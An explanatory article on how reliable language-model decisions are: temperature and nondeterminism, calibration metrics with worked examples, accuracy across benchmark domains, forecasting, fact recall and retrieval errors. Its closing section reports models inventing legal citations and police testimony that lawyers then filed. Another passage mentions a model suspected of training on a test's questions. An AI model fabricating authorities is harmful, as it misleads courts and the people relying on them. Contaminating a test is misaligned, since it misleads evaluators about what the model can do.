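# Which decisions language models handle poorly, and how to tell when a model should not decide

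## How a language model's decisions are made and scored

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. It answers a request by producing one small piece of text after another. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer questions, sort incoming cases, choose actions and carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The models handle some of these decisions very well and others badly, so anyone who wants to hand a decision over needs to know how often the model errs on decisions of that kind, and whether its output shows any sign of the error.

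### From scores to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example in which a customer has asked about a refund and the model has four possible next tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering the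 temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 45%.

Another program, the decoder, then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (usually called "temperature zero") or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy case at temperature 1, drawing at random leads to an action other than looking up the order in more than a third of runs. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Each token depends on the ones before it, so long answers usually take longer than short ones. The time from sending a request to receiving a usable answer is called latency.

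### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can generate text called "reasoning" or "thinking" before they answer. This text consists of ordinary tokens produced by the same loop as the answer. It works as a scratchpad because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows. Answering this way takes longer because the reasoning is usually much longer than the reply (*HyperThink*, 2026). With the mode switched off, a model can still work in steps by writing them in the reply itself.

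How much reasoning helps depends on the model and the task. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models had to tell which way the symbols on eye charts were pointing. Reasoning raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 to 85 seconds. GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% in its fast mode to 93.3% with reasoning, and its time rose from 70 to 104 seconds. Operators timed the trials with a stopwatch, so these times include some handling. On problems about moving mechanical parts, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that reasoning cut several types of error by factors of three to five, while response time for some models rose more than tenfold.

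Thinking can also make a model perform worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. The paper's explanation is that when a model has nearly mastered a task, the extra text mostly adds variation in the form of the answer. Test results for a model with thinking switched on therefore do not carry over to the same model with it switched off, or vice versa.

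### Why the same request can get different answers

A model's answers to the same request can differ even at temperature zero, which removes the obvious cause, random draws. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

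The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. A request's scores can therefore vary slightly depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher.

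The laboratory also published a fix: calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. The routines are slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the improved version of the routines. Developers of serving software have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but the problem remains. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), from November, still warns that testers wrongly assume temperature zero gives repeatable results.

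Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) show that this numerical noise has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a verdict depends on one token, such as "yes" or "no", the noise is therefore likely to flip only close calls. Larger changes come from outside the calculation. A database entry may have changed since the last run, a search may return different documents, or the provider may have updated the model. Hydari and Iqbal add that small differences matter more when software acts on the text, because a few changed tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation.

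### Informing, recommending, deciding

The same model can play three roles in a decision. It supplies information when it reports that a parcel arrived nine days late and a clerk weighs that against the rest of the file. It recommends when it writes "approve the refund" and the clerk then decides for themselves. It decides when its output goes straight to the payment system. The output may be identical in the last two cases, so the model's role depends on whether someone actually assesses the refund before it is paid.

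A recommendation becomes a decision when the person who receives it stops working through the case themselves. Suppose a clerk gets 100 recommendations a day and ten are wrong. If the clerk reworks every file without error, they catch all ten. If they rework one file in ten, picked at random, and approve the others unread, they will on average let nine of the ten through, although the records show human approval for every refund paid. Information can become a decision in the same way. If company rules grant a refund whenever a parcel is more than a week late, and nobody looks up the delivery date, then a model's statement that the parcel was nine days late decides the refund.

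A "delegated decision" is a choice that takes effect as the model made it, or that a person approves without working it out again. The clerk who reworks one file in ten has therefore delegated ninety of the hundred decisions.

### Ten answers and two sets of confidences

Scoring starts with cases for which someone knows the right answer. Suppose a company tries two models, A and B, for sending each of ten complaints to one of eight departments. The models agree on the department for each complaint and differ only in the confidence they state.

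| Complaint | Right department? | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 6 | no | 90% | 70% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 70% |
| 8 | yes | 60% | 70% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 70% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 70% for both models. The error rate is the share that are wrong, 30%.

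When a model can abstain, meaning decline to answer instead of guessing, its accuracy and error rate can each be calculated in two ways. Suppose the company has the models abstain whenever their confidence is below 50%. Model A then declines complaints 9 and 10 and gets seven of the other eight right. Its accuracy is 87.5% and its error rate 12.5% on the complaints it answered, but across all ten its accuracy is still 70% and its error rate is 10%. Both methods are legitimate, so a published figure means little unless readers know which was used. A stricter rule does not always help. With a threshold of 80%, model A answers six complaints and gets five right, about 83%, because the rule discards two correct answers and keeps the confident mistake on complaint 6. No threshold helps with model B, because it answers either every complaint or none.

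**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Of all the answers a model gives at 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Model A's average confidence is 70%, the same as its accuracy, which looks perfect until one splits the answers up. Those at 90% were right 83% of the time, those at 60% always, and those at 20% never. Expected calibration error, or ECE, captures this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence:

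ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

With one bin for each level of confidence, model A's ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model B has a single bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is zero.

Model B therefore gets a perfect score even though its confidences don't indicate which three complaints it got wrong. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero calibration error on the cases used to calculate that accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Sorting model A's answers into just two bins, above and below 50%, halves its ECE to 0.08. Mixing different kinds of case can hide errors in the same way. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving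 Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a constant 60% confidence applied to two versions of a model, one 50% accurate and the other 70%. The ECE is zero over the pooled answers but 0.1 for each version separately.

Model B lacks **discrimination**, the ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). You can compute it without drawing the curve by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs here. A pair earns one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point for a tie. AUROC is the total points divided by the number of pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

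Model A's mistakes on complaints 9 and 10 rank below all seven right answers, which adds 14 points. Its mistake on complaint 6 ties with five right answers, which adds 2.5 points, and outranks the other two, which adds none. The total is 16.5 out of 21, or 0.79. Model B ties on every pair, so it scores exactly 0.5.

The **Brier score** responds to both properties at once. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

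Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − c)²

where n is the number of answers, p is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A's five right answers at 90% cost 0.01 each, its two at 60% cost 0.16 each and its two mistakes at 20% cost 0.04 each. Complaint 6 alone costs 0.81, nearly two-thirds of the total of 1.26. The average is 0.126. Model B pays 0.09 for each right answer and 0.49 for each wrong one, an average of 0.21. The Brier score therefore prefers model A, while ECE prefers model B.

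The Brier score is the better guide for someone deciding which complaints to check by hand. It is also harder to game than ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE towards zero, but the Brier score is at its best only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. However, when the models being compared differ in accuracy, more right answers improve the Brier score even if the confidences are no more trustworthy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that accurate models can look well calibrated on such overall measures while remaining highly overconfident.

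Model B is invented, but real models come close to it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small open models. The models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and their confidence clustered at the same few high values even when the answer was wrong.

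Besides asking the model for its confidence, testers can read it from token probabilities, or ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Matta and colleagues compared these methods on 1,500 factual questions with one Qwen reasoning model. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and a method based on token probabilities had 0.60. Repeated sampling reached 0.83 but required running each question 16 times. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence given before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve this sort of problem, from confidence given afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right.

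### Two Brier scales

Published Brier scores come on two scales. The formula above, used in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses only the option the model chose and runs from 0 to 1. The other version, used in *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds up the squared gaps for every option and runs from 0 to 2.

With only two options, the second figure is exactly double the first. With more than two, there is no fixed conversion, so figures on the two scales cannot be compared. Model A's mistake on complaint 6 scores 0.81 on the first scale and anywhere from 1.62 to 1.82 on the second, depending on how the model spread its remaining 10% over the other seven departments. Someone who guesses on four-option questions, and states 25% confidence each time, scores 0.1875 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second. A Brier score of 0.3 on such questions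 is therefore worse than guessing if it was calculated on the first scale, but much better than guessing if it was calculated on the second.

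## Sorting the decision: where error rates are high and where they are low

A single model can be right 95% of the time on questions about tables and logs and 62% of the time on questions about future events. An overall accuracy figure therefore says little about any particular use. Six questions about the decision itself help to place it before anyone runs a test:

- Does the answer turn on an exact fact? A model that reads a delivery date in an order record has an easier job than one that must recall a date from training.
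- Does the world change while the model works? A chess position stays as it is until someone moves, but traffic doesn't wait, and a correct answer can arrive too late to use.
- Must one harm be traded against another? Blocking a genuine payment and letting a fraudulent one through are both errors. Accuracy counts them equally, although they rarely cost the same.
- Does one choice shape the next? An early mistake can change the situation in which the model makes every later choice. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test with images, video and audio, found that accuracy on separate questions did not predict progress in such sequences.
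- Can someone check the result? A program can run code to see whether it works. Nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened or failed to happen.
- Can someone undo it? Moving an email to the wrong folder is easy to put right, and deleting it for good is not.

Being able to check or undo a decision limits the harm an error can do, though it doesn't make the model more accurate. An error rate of 10% may be fine for filing emails but far too high for deleting them.

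### Accuracy in thirteen domains

The broadest comparison across kinds of decision is System1-Arena, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It covers 30 models and has 92,125 questions in 105 tasks. For each question, the model reads a text, such as a message or a code change, and answers yes or no, picks one option from a list, or picks a level on a scale. The questions and their correct answers come from 268 public sources. Some answers are test results or known outcomes, and others are the judgements of experts or paid annotators.

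The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 81.1% right across the 87 tasks that ask for a judgement on a given input. Its results by domain follow.

| Domain | Example of a decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | Does this table break a data-quality rule? | 95.2% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Does the cited passage support the claim? | 91.6% |
| Safety and moderation | Is this request harmful? | 86.2% |
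| Code | Does this patch fix the fault? | 82.0% |
| Text classification | Is this email phishing? | 79.7% |
| Subjective judgements | Which answer did most people give? | 79.6% |
| Professional domains | How urgent is this emergency patient? | 79.5% |
| Retrieval and matching | Are these two listings the same product? | 78.8% |
| Judging other models' outputs | Is this summary faithful to its source? | 77.8% |
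| Batch processing of texts | Is this job advert fraudulent? | 77.7% |
| Dialogue | Does this customer need a human? | 76.5% |
| Routing | Which tool should handle this request? | 72.3% |
| Forecasting | Which fuel price will rise most in 90 days? | 61.6% |

A stronger model helps much more with some of these decisions than with others. The far cheaper GPT-6 Luna was 18 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on structured data but less than four points behind on retrieval and matching. On safety and moderation, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, reaching 90.9%.

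The domains in the table differ in more than difficulty, so their scores don't rank them from easy to hard. For example, the number of options ranges from two to 255. If every forecasting question had two options, guessing would score 50%, and the forecasting score of 61.6% would be less than a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If every question had ten options, guessing would score 10%, and 61.6% would be more than halfway.

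The labels also contain errors from the sources Chen and colleagues used. If one label in ten is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 90%. The highest possible accuracy is lower in forecasting because the outcomes themselves are uncertain. When an event has a 60% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows that will pick the wrong outcome four times in ten.

The testing conditions lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot switch its reasoning off, so it ran at its lowest reasoning effort, and it had one attempt at each question. Refusals and unusable replies counted as wrong. More reasoning effort would probably raise some scores, but it would not correct wrong labels or make the future more predictable.

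Whether a figure carries over to a reader's own work also depends on how common each answer is there. Chen and colleagues balanced the classes in tasks about rare events, so those events are much more common in the benchmark than in real life. Suppose a model catches 90% of fraudulent job adverts and clears 90% of honest ones, which makes its accuracy 90% however common fraud is. If half of all adverts are fraudulent, 90% of those it flags will be fraudulent. In one of the benchmark's sources, only 866 of 17,880 adverts are fraudulent, and 31% of those it flags would be.

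The domain averages also combine different tasks. The 79.5% average for "professional domains" covers essay grading, contract clauses, consumer credit and emergency triage, so it is not an estimate for any one of them. Chen and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is fit for legal, medical or financial decisions.

### Forecasting against the experts

Forecasting was the hardest domain for 25 of the 29 models with results in the table's domains. People find it hard too, and the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as expert forecasters.

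The best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives AI bots the same questions as ten professional forecasters and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It combines the forecasts of the ten leading bots and scores them against the professionals' combined forecast. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026) reports the latest score, −0.26, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its difference from zero could easily be due to chance.

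These figures are for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, Wilson reports, and when people and bots competed individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A business that asks an ordinary chatbot for a sales forecast can't assume it will get expert quality. The leading systems add many steps to what the model does by itself. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and combines the forecasts of several models.

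The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, also evaluates Cassi's system. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from them, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses extrapolation to account for the gap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus results avoid this problem because people and AI systems forecast in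 the same season.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old verdict that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, and so has an interest here too.

How well models forecast probably depends on the kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that models may have an advantage on questions generated from economic and other data series, where much of the work is looking up numbers and past frequencies. Forecasting one-off events often requires more judgement. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on the 21 questions with numerical answers and lost on the nine multiple-choice ones, but these are small samples.

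A model's forecasts may still not be safe to act on automatically, even if they are as accurate as experts' forecasts. If the best available estimate is a 60% chance that something will happen, anyone who acts as though it will happen will often be wrong, whether the estimate came from a person or a model.

### Calculations that take an expert a day

Models do far better on some problems that very few people can solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, each with an answer that a model could neither look up nor guess. A world expert in the right specialty would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

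GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each on average. Without web search it solved 46. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but closer examination showed that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Faulty answer keys are a wider problem in this field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade models' answers and found broken evaluations and leading benchmarks that were close to saturation.

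Not all models do this well yet. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Some of their errors would have been obvious to a specialist. In one problem on four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per setting, so small differences between scores mean little.

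The sorting questions help explain why the strongest models did so well. The problems had definite answers, nothing changed while the models worked, and most had up to eight hours. The one problem that no model solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording was slightly loose. Chandra and colleagues also say that, in their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when stuck, though they did not measure this.

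How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will do it. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 research problems in physics but scored 68.0% on the routing questions in System1-Arena, which include picking the right tool for a request. The comparison is imperfect because Astra worked at maximum effort with tools on the physics problems and at its lowest effort on the routing questions, some of which have doubtful labels. In a simpler example, Grok without reasoning had trouble with the eye charts described earlier, which opticians give to small children.

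### A refund, a drug dose and a shortlist

The six questions give quite different results for three everyday decisions.

| Question | Refund | Drug dose | Shortlist of job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact? | Yes, in the order record | Yes: weight, kidney function, dose limits | For qualifications, but not for suitability |
| Changing world? | Rarely | The patient can get worse within hours | Rarely |
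| Harm against harm? | Usually small sums | Too much against too little | A good applicant missed against a weak one interviewed |
| Shapes the next choice? | Little | Yes, through the patient's response | Yes, only people on the list can get the job |
| Possible to check? | Yes, against the record and the rules | Yes, before anyone gives it | Hardly, for those rejected |
| Possible to undo? | Usually | Often not | Only until someone fills the post |

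A model can reasonably decide refunds that fall under a clear rule and below a set amount, if it reads the order record. It is more likely to get exceptions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 76.5% on the five dialogue tasks in System1-Arena, one of which is deciding whether to pass a customer to a human. A company is better off listing the exceptions it can foresee, such as large sums or repeated claims, and having ordinary software send those cases to staff.

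Calculating a drug dose is much simpler than solving the physics problems, but a model could easily repeat one of the errors made there. Chandra and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 took starting values from a published paper although the problem specified different ones. In the same way, a model could calculate a dose using a textbook patient's weight instead of the actual patient's, and the result might look normal. A model can prepare the calculation, but a pharmacist or clinician should redo it from the patient's record before anyone gives the drug. A simple program can also block any dose above the permitted maximum.

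Errors in drawing up a shortlist are the hardest of the three to find, though the task may look the least demanding. An employer sees how the people it hired perform but never learns how those it rejected would have done, so a model could turn away good applicants for years without anyone noticing. A model can usefully check stated requirements, such as a driving licence, and point to the relevant line in each application. A person should still read the applications before ranking the applicants, and if the model does reject anyone, a person should reread a random sample of the rejected applications.

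## When the decision needs an exact fact

When a decision depends on an exact fact, reading the fact from a record is much less risky than **closed-book recall**, which means answering from what the model stored in training, without search or documents.

Language models get names, dates, doses, quotations and citations wrong more often than general explanations, probably because of how they produce text. Many textbooks explain that patients with weak kidneys need lower doses of some drugs, and a model can say this in hundreds of acceptable ways. The right dose of one drug at one level of kidney function may appear in only a few documents, and only one number is correct. The surrounding words do little to rule out other numbers, which would fit the sentence just as well. Unless the model declines to answer, it picks one of the numbers that fit, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether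 the dose is right.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. The Google study *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably use for training. A model wrote ten questions about each fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

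| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2 | The opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, for the model to continue |
| Recall, direct | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recall, reversed | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions again, with four options each |

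The team put the questions to 13 models, with reasoning on and off, and collected eight answers to each question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counted as having stored a fact if it passed at least one of the two storage questions, and as able to recall the fact if it passed all four recall questions. The team always ran the storage questions with reasoning off, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

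Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them with reasoning off, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it on.

In these recall figures, missing one question in four was enough to fail, so they don't give the chance of a wrong answer to a single question. But Wikipedia is an easy source because it covers fairly prominent subjects. A model would probably do worse on trade catalogues or local regulations.

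The storage questions may also measure more than storage, because they come with about a hundred words of the original article, which contain clues that a bare question lacks. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passage, but they could not look inside the commercial models to confirm that they had stored a fact. This doubt matters little when deciding whether to rely on a model, because either way the model produces the fact in one setting and misses it in another. A correct answer in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the same fact right in use.

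Small models more often lack the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%. As the models grew, failures to recall stored facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google's August summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that further gains may come less from bigger models than from better use of what models already store.

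### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails most often on rare facts. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives a typical example of a simple question on a niche topic: who played harmonica on the theme of the television series *The Rockford Files*? (It was Tommy Morgan.) Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But with reasoning off, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

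Reversed questions are also harder. An article about Oasis names the band before the club where it played its first gig. A model may correctly name the club, the Boardwalk, when asked about Oasis, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it.

The difference disappears when the model can choose from a list. With four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. So a company that wants a model to name the product a customer is describing should supply the product list if it can. The list should include "none of these", or the model will have to pick a product even when the right one is missing.

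Rewording the question is unlikely to help. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal questions close to Wikipedia's wording and conversational versions.

### Why a fast answer is less reliable

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two. With reasoning, the models trained for it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed when answering directly.

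This is surprising at first, because where Oasis first played is a single fact, with nothing to work out. Reasoning probably helps by making the text before the answer more like the text in which the model met the fact during training, for example by first covering the band's early days in Manchester. Calderon and colleagues considered whether reasoning simply produces more varied guesses, some of them lucky, but rejected this because the models trained to reason became more consistently right with reasoning on. Deduction from other facts may play some part, but reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model had not stored.

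Leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by reasoning. A quick reply is therefore less reliable on exact facts, but reasoning takes longer, which matters when a decision has a deadline. If a small model never stored the fact, reasoning won't help much and someone has to supply it.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

Language models have quickly become better at recalling facts without looking them up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,000 short questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18. The researchers started from an OpenAI test of 4,326 questions and removed near-duplicates, questions with doubtful answers, and some others. The original test had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

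In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 77.3%.

Haas and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had found hard, so an error rate of 23% on this test does not mean that the model gets 23% of everyday questions wrong. But the test is lenient about numbers, accepting approximate answers to many questions. The correct number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019 is 8,282, but any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as right. For visitors to Edinburgh Castle, the margin is about 5% either way. Such margins are sensible in a test of general knowledge, but a payment that is 1% off is wrong.

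Scores from different dates may also reflect different instructions. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, where the research group Epoch AI documents its own runs, the group began telling models to guess on August 27, 2026, and withdrew its earlier scores. Some models had scored low mainly because they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the new instruction should change Gemini's score very little. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test's questions.

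### Looking the fact up

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up the fact. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as search, the models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on separate tests of memory, search and supplied documents. (A fourth test uses images.) The memory test has 2,104 commonly asked questions that Wikipedia can answer. Five open models had failed every one of them. The search test has 1,884 questions, and all the models used the same search engine. In the document test, people asked for summaries, rewrites or answers based on a text that could run to dozens of pages.

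| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The choice of model matters much less when the model can search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 points higher than GPT-5 mini on questions answered from memory, but only 16 points higher on questions answered with search. Part of the memory gap is because GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined.

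The memory and search columns come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of searching. The search questions are harder, because many require several facts in a row and the team dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. To answer one of them, the model must identify three Olympic boxers and add up their birth years. If each year has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is only 86%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's nearly equal scores on memory and search therefore don't show that searching was useless to it.

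The document scores are low for a task in which the answer is in the document, partly because the marking is strict. A response fails if it contains one unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful. If a response makes 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, all 20 will be supported only 67% of the time. The marking is also imprecise. The two models that Cheng and colleagues used as judges agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of a sample of 320 responses.

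Accuracy on long summaries is a poor guide to accuracy on a decision that needs one fact from a short record. The tables and logs in System1-Arena are a closer test, and Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in the FACTS table, scored 95.2% on them. A business should therefore give the model only the record that holds the fact it needs and ask for that fact, rather than hand over the whole file and ask for a report.

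### Errors that remain after a lookup

Even with search, models give wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer 17% of the search questions in FACTS and got about 12% of the rest wrong.

Sometimes the model finds the wrong source. A search for a person may return someone else with the same name, and a search for a product may return last year's version. Sources also contradict each other. When Haas and colleagues checked a late draft of their test, they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The near-perfect results with tools therefore apply to questions on which the sources agree. Someone looking up a fact at work cannot discard ambiguous or disputed questions, so they should decide in advance which source to trust. For a refund, that is the company's own order record, even if it conflicts with the customer's email.

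A source can also be out of date. Prices, office-holders, opening hours and dosing guidance all change, but a page with the old information can stay online for years, and a model that quotes it accurately will be wrong. The FACTS scores don't measure this error because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years, and they say their tests leave out fast-changing information. It is safest for the model to query the live database. If it has to use web pages or files, the system can require a date on each source and reject any that are too old for the purpose.

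The last kind of error is misreading the right source. A model asked for a child's dose may take the adult dose from the same table, or it may give the date a contract was signed as the date it took effect. These mistakes are hard to spot because the citation is real and the number appears in the document. It helps to have the model quote the exact passage along with its answer. Software can then check that the passage appears word for word in the source, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones. When the stakes are high, a person still has to compare the passage with the answer, which takes seconds.

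### Citations to cases that do not exist

Court filings can end up with false citations when nobody looks them up. A legal citation combines the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. The format is so regular that a model can easily produce a citation that looks real, but every part must be right for a reader to find the case. The general point of law may be correct even when the citation is wrong.

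State and federal judges in the United States are disciplining more and more lawyers for filing AI-written documents without checking them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In the New Mexico case, ChatGPT had made up police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who used it.

The penalties vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief filed in a Delaware federal court that cited invented authorities. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The judge did not fine the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*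 reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs because three of the lawyer's filings had relied on fictitious cases and rulings.

A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case in which a lawyer had filed false AI-generated citations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations.

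Court decisions show that a lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't prove the lawyer checked its citations. A lawyer who signs without looking them up has delegated the choice of authorities to the model, in the sense used here, but is still responsible for it. The decisions can't show how often models invent citations, because they leave out inventions that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed.

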